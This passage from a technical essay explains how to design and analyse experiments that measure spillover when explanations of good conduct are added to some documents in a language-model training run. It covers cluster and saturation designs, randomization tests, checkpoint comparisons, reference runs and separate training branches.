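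Viviano and colleagues don't need a map, only a network of which units affect which. They choose clusters to minimize the worst possible mean squared error:

ψ × (sum of squared cluster sizes ÷ n²) + φ² × (average crossing share)²

Here φ (phi) is the largest spillover a unit could receive, and ψ (psi) depends on the range of the outcomes. The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. The same expression shows when clusters are worth using at all. For K clusters of equal size with an average crossing share of b, they beat individual randomization if

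φ² × K × (1 − b²) ≥ ψ

To apply this, the developer subtracts 50 from each percentage so that outcomes run from −50 to 50, which makes ψ 10,000. With 400 clusters and a crossing share of 0.25, clusters are the better choice if spillover could be more than about 5.2 points. This threshold is cautious because it assumes the worst case, in which the outcomes of all the documents in a cluster rise and fall together. With the running example's correlation of 0.1, the threshold drops to about 1.3 points. Spillover of 8 points is above both thresholds, so clusters are better in either case.

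In the Chinese insurance data, the method of Viviano and colleagues chose many more clusters than there were villages. Half of the ties crossed village boundaries, and smaller groups drawn around the actual ties worked better than villages. In simulations based on these data, the method's error averaged 8.6 percent above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 25 to 54 percent for three standard clustering algorithms. One setting had spillover that travelled further than the method assumes, but no setting had spillover that reached every unit equally, as a change in the trained model's general behaviour would.

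### Leaving out buffer topics

An experimenter can leave units near cluster borders out of the comparison instead of making clusters larger. Researchers who run geographic trials call this the "fried-egg" design because they treat whole clusters but measure outcomes only in the centers, or yolks. For documents, the buffer would consist of topics that resemble topics in other clusters. Declining to flatter a user, for example, would belong in the buffer between an honesty cluster and a kindness cluster because it involves both. Documents in the buffer would stay in the training run with their cluster's treatment, but the developer would ignore their outcomes.

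Leung points out that the fried-egg design measures the effect only for units in the middle of clusters, which may differ from the rest. It also throws away more data than necessary, because a unit near a border is still useful if the neighbouring clusters have the same treatment as its own. His estimator keeps such units, drops other border units, and weights each remaining unit by the inverse of its chance of being kept.

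In a simulation with 2,000 units and 159 clusters, this rule dropped 11 percent of the units. The true effect was about 4, and the rule cut the bias from 0.233 to 0.057 while raising the standard error only from 0.191 to 0.208. The share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true effect rose from 77 to 95 percent. When Leung applied the rule to data from a cash-transfer experiment in Kenya, however, it dropped 40 percent of the villages, and the standard error for household consumption rose by about half.

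The rule works well only if each unit is close to few other clusters. In the running example, joining related topics in groups of ten lowered λ from 0.25 to 0.05, so most of the leakage into a topic comes from the other nine in its group. The chance that all nine have the same treatment as the topic is one in 512, so the rule would keep about one of the 400 topics. If most of the leakage came from two related topics, the rule would keep about 100, and the standard error would double.

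Another option is to choose, say, 200 topics that are far apart and leave the other 200 unexplained and unmeasured. This protects the control topics from spillover, but the explained topics don't receive the spillover they would if the developer explained everything, so the estimate would still fall short of the total effect. It would also apply only to unusually distinct topics. A direct comparison of treating everything with treating nothing requires each topic's neighbours to get the same treatment as the topic itself.

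### Documents that belong to several topics

Clustering requires each document to be in exactly one cluster, but a document about admitting a privacy mistake fits two of the developer's topics. Wettig and colleagues give each page a single topic, which hides such overlap, and leave multiple labels to future work. *Essential-Web v1.0* allows a second label in every category when a page fits two. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which labels web pages by culture, language and region, uses a topic model that gives each document a distribution over topics, such as 60 percent one topic and 40 percent another.

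If only a few documents are mixed, the developer can keep them in the run without explanations and leave them out of the comparison. If they make up 5 percent of every topic, only 95 percent of the documents in an explained topic have explanations, which lowers the estimate from 8 points to about 7.7. Giving mixed documents the treatment of their main topic would avoid this loss, but it would put some explanations in documents that are partly about a control topic.

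If two topics share many documents, it makes more sense to join them. But these joins can chain together, as they can with near-duplicates. If the overlaps linked topics at random, an average of just over one link per topic would be enough to start joining a large part of the collection into a single cluster. To limit this, the developer could join two topics only if they share some minimum fraction of their documents, such as a fifth, and otherwise leave out the documents that belong to both.

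### Treatments that no cluster can confine

Grouping documents into clusters can't contain the part of the spillover that reaches all of them, such as a general lesson that good conduct has reasons. Measuring how similar the documents are wouldn't reveal it, because it comes from what the explanations have in common.

The running example assumes that a quarter of the spillover is in this shared part, which may be too low for explanations of good conduct. If λ were above 0.625, the cluster estimate would fall below 5 points, and the developer would again drop a change worth making. If λ were 1, randomizing topics would give the same 2-point estimate as randomizing documents, with more than twice the standard error.

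The developer can make the treatment more local by limiting each explanation to reasons specific to its topic, without examples from other topics or general statements about good conduct. The language model that writes the explanations could also vary their wording, so that explained documents don't share a style across topics. But the experiment would then test a different treatment from the one the developer plans to use, and a weaker one if explanations work because they include general principles.

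When the treatment has to be general, clusters can't recover its total effect, however carefully the developer forms them. Every cluster is tested on the same model, so part of the effect reaches all of them equally, and varying the saturation between clusters doesn't reveal it. Measuring that part requires at least one more training run, with a different fraction of the collection explained.

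## Detecting spillover in the run and correcting the estimate

A developer who randomizes whole topics gets a single estimate of 8 points. That number doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from a document's own explanation and how much comes from explanations in similar documents, or establish whether anything leaks between topics. Several checks can partly answer these questions. Most depend on how the developer assigns the explanations and which checkpoints they save, so the developer has to plan the checks before the run starts.

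### Varying the saturation of clusters

One check for spillover comes from vaccine trials, where vaccinating some people can also protect their neighbours. In 2008, Hudgens and Halloran proposed a two-stage design in which the experimenter randomly assigns each cluster a saturation, the share of its units to treat, and then randomly selects which units to treat. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes this design as a compromise between randomizing units within every cluster and randomizing whole clusters.

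Suppose the developer assigns 200 topics to a saturation of 20 percent and the other 200 to 80 percent. Ten documents on each low-saturation topic receive an explanation, and 40 on each high-saturation topic. Half of all documents then have an explanation, as before. With the running example's values (a = 60, d = 2, s = 8 and λ = 0.25), the linear model gives approximately these averages.

| Saturation of the topic | Explained documents | Unexplained documents | All documents |
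|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.2% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 67.4% |

At either saturation, explained documents score 2 points higher than unexplained ones, which is the direct effect. To look for spillover, the developer compares the average scores of unexplained documents at the two saturations, which differ by 3.6 points. Each topic got its saturation at random, so without spillover these averages would differ only by chance.

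The standard error of this difference is about 1.6 points, using the standard deviation of 40 points and within-cluster correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier. A difference of 3.6 is therefore only just statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the true difference is 3.6, an experiment of this size would reach significance about 62 percent of the time. The methods in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) let experimenters plan for this before they choose the number of clusters.

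A gain of 3.6 points over a 60-point range of saturation corresponds to 6 points over the full range. Adding the direct effect gives 2 + 6 = 8 points as the estimated effect of explaining everything. The true total effect is 10 points, and the missing 2 come from leakage between clusters. Half the collection in the run has explanations, which adds 1 point to the score of every unexplained document, whatever the saturation of its own topic. Subtracting one group's score from the other's removes that point, so this design can't detect it.

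Vaccine researchers usually assume that there is no leakage between groups. *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, a review of trial methods, calls this assumption partial interference, meaning that people affect others in their own group but not in other groups. The assumption is plausible for towns that are far apart, but topics in a shared training run are never separated in this way because they train the same parameters.

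The vaccine literature also uses the term "total effect" differently. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* lists the four effects that Hudgens and Halloran defined. In the example, the direct effect is 2 points, and the indirect effect, which compares unexplained documents at the two saturations, is 3.6 points. Their total effect compares explained documents at 80 percent with unexplained ones at 20 percent and is 5.6 points. Their overall effect compares the averages for all documents at the two saturations and is 4.8 points. None of these equals the 10-point effect that the developer wants to know.

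Separating the direct effect from spillover makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Dividing the overall effect of 4.8 by the 0.6 difference in saturation also gives an estimate of 8, but its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 when the developer treats whole topics.

Economists disagree about whether such a design is necessary. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) attributes to Baird, Bohren, McIntosh and Özler the claim that saturation designs identify a set of new effects, and replies that any experiment can identify spillover if every possible assignment has some chance of occurring. That is true in principle but would help the developer very little. If a coin flip decides each document's treatment, the explained share of a topic varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. The developer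 could still estimate the 6-point slope from this variation, but with a standard error of about 10 points, compared with 2.6 in the saturation design.

### Running two designs side by side

Randomizing single documents gave an estimate of 2 points, and randomizing whole topics gave 8. Without interference, both methods would estimate the same effect, so the gap is evidence of spillover. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2017) turns this comparison into a test that needs only one experiment.

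The developer would split the 400 topics at random into two arms of 200, then explain a random half of the documents in one arm, regardless of topic, and every document on a random half of the topics in the other. The expected gap between the two estimates is 6 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. A test at the 5 percent level would detect a gap of this size about 82 percent of the time. This is more often than with the comparison of 20 and 80 percent, because this design includes topics at saturations of 0, around 50 and 100 percent, so treated shares differ more.

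The test doesn't require any model of how documents affect each other. Its most cautious form also doesn't assume that the estimates are normally distributed, but it requires a gap of more than 4.5 standard errors rather than about 2. The developer's gap of 2.9 standard errors would exceed the usual threshold but not the cautious one.

In Pouget-Abadie and colleagues' linear model, the expected gap is roughly the full spillover multiplied by the average share of a unit's neighbours that are in its own cluster. In the example, the gap is 8 × 0.75 = 6 points. If the clusters contained only 5 percent of the spillover, the gap would be 0.4 points, far too small to detect. If all the spillover were global, both arms would give an estimate of 2, and the developer might conclude that there was no spillover. A small gap can therefore mean either that there is little spillover or that the clusters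 don't contain it.

Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Detecting Network Effects*, used the test in two experiments on how LinkedIn ranks the posts its users see. In the second experiment, which covered 36 percent of users, the new ranking raised engagement (in disguised units) by 0.21 when they randomized users and by 0.54 when they randomized clusters. The p-value was 0.048, so a gap at least this large would occur about 5 percent of the time without interference.

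This is fairly weak evidence. The gap was significant only after the researchers subtracted each user's engagement before the change. Without that step the p-value was 0.26, and in the first experiment neither version of the test was significant. But the cluster estimate was higher every time, as one would expect if users respond to their contacts' activity. The clusters contained only 21 to 29 percent of the links between users, so even the higher estimate may be too low.

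The developer could copy two of their precautions. They ran the test on outcomes from before the change and found no significant gap. A gap there would have pointed to a fault in the assignment. The developer can run the same check on a checkpoint saved before the documents enter training. Subtracting that checkpoint's scores from the final ones should also make the estimates less noisy, if topics that start with high scores tend to end with them.

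A variant from *Optimizing cluster-based randomized experiments under a monotonicity assumption* (2018) compares two ways of forming clusters. The experimenter randomly divides the units between the two clusterings and runs a cluster experiment with each. The developer could group documents by topic in one and by task in the other. If spillover only adds to the benefit of treatment, the clustering with the higher estimate probably keeps more of the spillover within its clusters. This assumes that the clusterings would rank the same way if each were applied to all the documents instead of half, which holds in a linear model. But with only a handful of tasks, the estimate from the task clusters would be too noisy to rank the two clusterings reliably.

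### Looking for a pattern among untreated documents

The developer can also test whether unexplained documents score higher when they resemble explained ones. A document's exposure is the share of its similarity that it has with explained documents:

exposure of document i = (sum of wᵢⱼ over explained documents) ÷ (sum of wᵢⱼ over all other documents)

If spillover is local and positive, a plot of unexplained documents' scores against their exposure will slope upward. Unlike a comparison of saturations, this plot can show spillover between related topics in different clusters.

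The share of similar documents that are explained is a better measure than their number. Documents written from a common template have many similar documents, both explained and unexplained, and may also describe conduct that is easy to learn, which would produce a slope without any spillover if the number were used. Some kinds of document can still tend to have higher shares than others. To correct for this, the developer can simulate the random assignment a thousand times and subtract each document's average exposure across the simulations from its actual exposure.

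A flat plot is weak evidence against spillover. In the cluster experiment, about 1.6 of the 2 points of leakage come from the nine topics most closely related to each topic. The number of those nine that are explained varies somewhat by chance between control topics, but even with 200 control topics the estimated slope would have a standard error of almost 6 points, so the plot could miss this leakage. The plot would also be flat if the developer chose the wrong similarity measure, or if the explanations raised every score by the same amount.

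The usual formulas for the uncertainty of such a slope assume that documents' exposures are independent, but similar documents are exposed to the same neighbours. A randomization test avoids this assumption. In the simplest version, the experimenter supposes that the treatment has no effect on any document, so every outcome would have been the same under any other assignment. The experimenter can then redraw the assignment many times, recalculate the result each time, and see how often chance alone produces a result as large as the real one.

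A test for spillover is harder, because explanations may affect the documents that contain them even if nothing spills over. The developer doesn't know what an unexplained document would have scored with an explanation, so redrawing every assignment won't work. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, solve this by using only some units' outcomes, which they call focal units. For the developer's documents, the test has four steps:

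1. Choose the focal documents, for example a random half of the collection, without looking at the outcomes.
2. Keep the treatment of every focal document as it was, and redraw the treatment of the others by the original rules.
3. Calculate how strongly the focal documents' actual scores are related to their exposure under the new assignment.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of redrawn assignments in which the relationship is at least as strong as in the real one.

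If there is no spillover, the focal documents would have had the same scores under each of these assignments, so the p-value is exact at any sample size. A poor measure of similarity makes the test less likely to detect spillover but doesn't make false positives more likely.

Athey and colleagues also test how far interference reaches, for example whether people more than two links apart in a network affect each other. The developer could similarly test whether clusters are wide enough by holding fixed the treatment of every document that closely resembles a focal document and redrawing only the rest. A significant result would show that spillover reaches beyond the chosen level of similarity. The redrawing has to follow the original rules, so if the run randomized whole topics, the developer can redraw only whole topics.

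*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) adapts the method to the two-stage design. In its example, two clusters have 60 percent saturation and two have 20 percent. The experimenter picks the same number of untreated units from each cluster, averages their outcomes, and shuffles the four saturation labels. The labels can be arranged in only six ways, so the p-value can't be lower than one in six. This limit would matter with only a handful of task clusters, but it doesn't with 400 topics.

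The developer has to pick the same number of unexplained documents from every topic. In the developer's experiment, each low-saturation topic has 40 unexplained documents and each high-saturation topic has 10. If the developer averaged all of them, a topic's average would have come from a different set of documents had the topic been given the other label, and the test could be wrong. Using 10 documents from every topic makes the test valid but raises the standard error from 1.6 to 1.7 points.

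Liu and colleagues extend the test to two other hypotheses. The first is that moving from the lower saturation to the higher raises no document's untreated outcome by more than a chosen amount, such as 1 point. Testing this may be more useful than testing whether spillover is exactly zero, which it almost never will be in a shared model. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that at least one document's outcome rises by more than the chosen amount, but not that the average does. The second hypothesis is that untreated outcomes never fall as saturation rises. If the test rejects this, some spillover is negative, so the developer can't assume the within-run estimate is a lower bound. Failing to reject it is only weak evidence that no spillover is negative, because a small experiment might have missed the negative effects.

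They applied these tests to a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi, comparing schoolgirls who weren't offered money across areas where different shares of girls were. The tests rejected none of the limits on spillover at the 5 percent level, but with so few areas in each group, this is weak evidence that spillover was absent. In simulations based on the same data, ordinary regression could reject true limits on spillover too often, which is a reason to prefer randomization tests when there are few clusters.

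### Watching scores just after similar documents

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, so the developer can use checkpoints to test the model on unexplained documents before and after it trains on similar explained ones. When Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked individual batches of text, the probability the model assigned to a batch jumped immediately after training on it, and much of the gain then disappeared. Spillover may follow a similar pattern, in which case it would be easiest to measure right after the model trains on the explained documents.

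This works only if the documents on each topic are close together in the training run. Suppose the developer puts each topic's documents in one short block, places the blocks in random order, and saves a checkpoint before and after each block. After the block on admitting mistakes, the developer tests the model on admitting doubt, a topic it hasn't reached yet. A higher score could come from the explanations or from the plain descriptions of good conduct in the same block. To isolate spillover from the explanations, the developer should compare the average rise after blocks at 80 percent saturation with the average rise after blocks at 20 percent.

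This comparison works only if the explanations take effect quickly. It would miss an effect that builds up over thousands of documents or appears late, as emergent misalignment can. It also doesn't show how much of an early effect remains at the end of training. Half-trained models may not answer prompts well enough for their behavior to be tested, so the developer may have to measure their loss on a good answer instead.

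### Why subtracting a trend doesn't remove spillover

Researchers also use checkpoints to estimate effects in runs where nobody assigned the treatment at random. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured how much language models memorize texts from a single pass over their training data. They used a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

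estimate = (change in score for trained texts) − (change in score for untrained texts)

The score here is the log probability that the model gives a text, and each change in score is measured from the last checkpoint before the model trains on the batch in question. The researchers studied the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public data and checkpoints. They scored about 14,300 sequences from the training data and 2,000 held-out sequences at 96 points in training.

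Larger models memorized more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. Training on a text had the strongest effect when the learning rate was high, and in the larger models the remaining effect levelled off after about 25,000 further updates. By the end, the models had memorized the most recent texts best. A model with 410 million parameters was enough to predict the pattern for the largest model. These results can help with planning an experiment, since a document's effect may depend on when it appears in training.

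The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model hadn't trained on the trained texts, their average score would have changed by as much as the untrained texts' average did. This is weaker than assuming the two groups are alike, because one group can start with higher scores, but spillover can violate even this weaker assumption.

Suppose the developer explains a random half of the documents. Just before the model trains on any of them, it shows the right conduct on 45 percent of prompts for both groups. At the end of training, the figures are 66 percent for explained documents and 64 percent for unexplained ones. These are rises of 21 and 19 points, so the estimate is 2 points. Without any explanations, both groups would have reached only 60 percent, a rise of 15 points. The unexplained documents' rise therefore includes 4 points of spillover, and subtracting it lowers the estimate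 from 6 points to 2.

The estimate is still correct for the direct effect, because an explained document would have gained the same 4 points without its own explanation. Lesci and colleagues study this kind of effect, so spillover doesn't bias their results as long as trained and untrained texts receive equal amounts of it. The amounts may differ if developers remove near-duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. The model may then do better on a held-out text because it trained on a near-copy, while the trained texts have no near-copies left to give them the same benefit.

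Suppose a trained text's score rises by 5 units and a held-out text's by 2, and 1 of those 2 units comes from training on a near-copy. Subtracting gives an estimate of 3 units, but the effect of training on the text is 4. Lesci and colleagues note that the two sets may differ in this way, and argue that their method still works if the trends are parallel. They don't list spillover among the study's limitations.

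Checking that the two groups had parallel trends before the treatment is useful, but it can't rule out spillover that begins with the treatment. If the developer spreads the documents throughout training, there may also be no starting score unaffected by spillover, because explanations the model trained on early will already have raised its scores on documents that come later.

### Comparing with a reference run

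Comparisons within the main run miss any effect that the explanations have on explained and unexplained documents alike. To detect this shared effect, the developer can do a reference run without explanations and compare the scores of unexplained documents in the two runs.

In the saturation experiment, unexplained documents scored 62.2 percent at 20 percent saturation and 65.8 percent at 80 percent. A straight line through these two points reaches 61 percent at zero saturation. In the reference run, the same documents averaged 60 percent. Explaining half of the collection would therefore raise scores by 1 point even on topics with no explanations of their own. If this shared effect grows in proportion to the treated share, explaining everything would add 2 points. The estimated total effect is 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 points.

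A shift of 1 point is hard to establish. If scores typically vary by about 1 point between runs, as in the pilot, one reference run isn't enough to distinguish the shift from chance. More reference runs would show how much scores vary by chance and give a better baseline. But the main run happens only once, so its score will still include some chance variation.

The two runs should have the same starting parameters, data order and learning-rate schedule. Bordt and Pawelczyk could use AI2's released model as a reference partly because they kept to its schedule for the first 90,000 of their 100,000 updates. The reference run should also have other text in place of the explanations. Otherwise the main run has more training data, and a difference between the runs could come from the amount of text rather than the content of the explanations.

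A developer who doesn't have the budget for a full-size reference run can train two smaller models of the same size, one without explanations and one with half the documents explained. The developer should compare their scores with each other, not with the large model's. The difference estimates the shared effect at the small size, and the developer has to assume that it carries over to the large one. A shorter reference run at full size avoids this assumption. It starts from a checkpoint saved just before the first explanation and continues without explanations for as long as the budget allows.

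### Correcting the estimate

Correcting for spillover requires specifying which differences in treatment affect a document's outcome. Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii developed a general method for this using an *exposure mapping*, a rule that sorts the enormous number of possible assignments into a few kinds of exposure. In the saturation experiment, a natural mapping combines a document's own treatment with the saturation of its topic. This gives four exposures, and the earlier table's averages for explained and unexplained documents estimate the outcome under each.

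The experimenter also has to calculate each unit's probability of each exposure. In the example, every document has a 40 percent chance of being unexplained in a low-saturation topic and a 10 percent chance of being unexplained in a high-saturation one. Because these chances are the same for every document, simple averages are enough. With a more detailed mapping, such as one based on whether most of a document's ten closest matches have explanations, the chances differ between documents. The experimenter then weights each document's outcome by the inverse of its probability of receiving the exposure it got, as in Ugander and colleagues' method for networks.

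The method relies on a correct mapping, meaning that a document must have the same outcome under any two assignments that give it the same exposure. This assumption is easier to defend in a sparse network of friends than in a training run, where interference is dense and unobserved, according to Even and colleagues. The developer's mapping leaves out explanations on other topics. Half the collection has explanations under every assignment the experiment allows, so an effect they have on all documents equally doesn't distort comparisons between the four exposures. But the results apply only to runs in which half the collection has explanations.

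The developer should choose the mapping before seeing the results. If the developer tests for spillover first, then reports the simple difference when the test finds none and a corrected estimate when it finds some, ordinary p-values don't account for that choice. For experiments like this, *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) proposes fixing the mapping in advance and using randomization tests that take the first result into account.

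An exposure mapping by itself gives estimates only for the exposures that occurred. The developer has to extrapolate from saturations of 20 and 80 percent to 0 and 100, and the estimate of 8 points assumes that spillover within a topic grows linearly with the treated share. Suppose it grows with the square root of that share instead, reaching the same 6 points when the whole topic has explanations. Spillover would then be 2.7 points at 20 percent and 5.4 at 80 percent. The developer would calculate a slope of 4.5 and a total of 6.5 points, although the correct figure without leakage would still be 8.

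A straight line always fits the averages from two saturations, so the developer needs at least a third saturation to see a curve. Including some topics at 0 and 100 percent is better still, because the developer then measures both ends directly. However, spreading the same number of topics over more saturations makes each average less precise.

Leakage requires another assumption if there is no reference run. In the linear model, the slope within topics is s(1 − λ), which the developer has estimated as 6 points. The total effect is therefore

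total effect = 2 + 6 ÷ (1 − λ)

The developer doesn't know λ, but can calculate the total effect for a range of values.

| Assumed λ | Full spillover (points) | Total effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 26 |

If the developer can argue that λ is no more than 0.4, the total effect is between 8 and 12 points. The pilot's row with 300 dissimilar topics is some evidence that λ is near 0.25, since it implies about 2 points of leakage when all 400 topics are explained. Similarity scores are less reliable, because the result depends heavily on how the developer treats low scores.

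These bounds also assume that the shared part of the spillover has the same sign as the part within topics. If explanations help similar documents but slightly harm the rest, the total effect is below 8. Sampling error widens the range as well. At a λ of 0.25, the correction raises the standard error of the estimated spillover from 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the increase is larger at higher λ. The bounds are least useful when spillover is mostly global, because the slope within topics is then close to zero, and dividing it by another number close to zero can give almost any estimate.

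### What to publish with the estimate

Someone who has to judge a within-run experiment needs enough detail to work out which spillover the experimenters could have missed. They should publish:

- the effect they want to know and the effect the design estimates, including the treated share of the collection
- the unit of randomization, the number of units, and how they formed any clusters
- the average outcome for treated and untreated documents at each saturation, as well as the differences
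- a standard error that accounts for the clusters
- each test for spillover and the smallest amount it would probably have detected
- the exposure mapping, and whether they chose it before seeing the outcomes
- the range of λ they consider plausible, their reasons, and the estimate at both ends of the range
- for a reference run, its size and length, how it differs from the main run, and how much two such runs differ by chance
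- any documents or test prompts they left out, and why

If the developer publishes only the 2-point difference between explained and unexplained documents, nobody else can check it against a reference run. Publishing the separate averages of 66 and 64 percent would let anyone who later trains a comparable model without explanations see that both are well above that model's 60 percent.

### When to train separate runs

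Some results warrant measuring the total effect directly. König and colleagues point out that researchers can always check a cheaper design by running the ideal experiment and comparing the results. A developer can come close to this by training two branches from the same checkpoint, saved before training on any of the documents. The branches continue on the same data, except that one has explanations in every document and the other has none. If the documents come in the last 2 percent of training, each branch takes 2 percent of the compute of a full run.

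A developer who wants only a direct effect, as in most studies of memorization, usually doesn't need branches. For the total effect, branches are worth running when the untreated documents score clearly differently from those in a reference run, because this shows that the main run has no clean control group. They are also worth running when the document-level and cluster-level estimates have opposite signs, or when outcomes at three or more saturations follow a curve that the developer can't extend with confidence. If the treatment is meant to teach a general principle, the developer has reason to plan branches from the start, even if no test within the run detects spillover.

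The developer should also use branches when the estimate is too uncertain to decide between the options. In the saturation experiment, the estimate of 8 points has a 95 percent interval from about 3.5 to 12.5, before any allowance for leakage. The explanations are worth writing only for a gain of at least 5 points, so the true gain could fall on either side of that threshold. Two branches with explanations and two without, each pair with a different data order, would use about 8 percent of the compute of a full run. If branches of the same kind differ by about 1 point, a total effect of 10 points would be easy to distinguish from that variation. The result would apply most directly to explanations added late in training.
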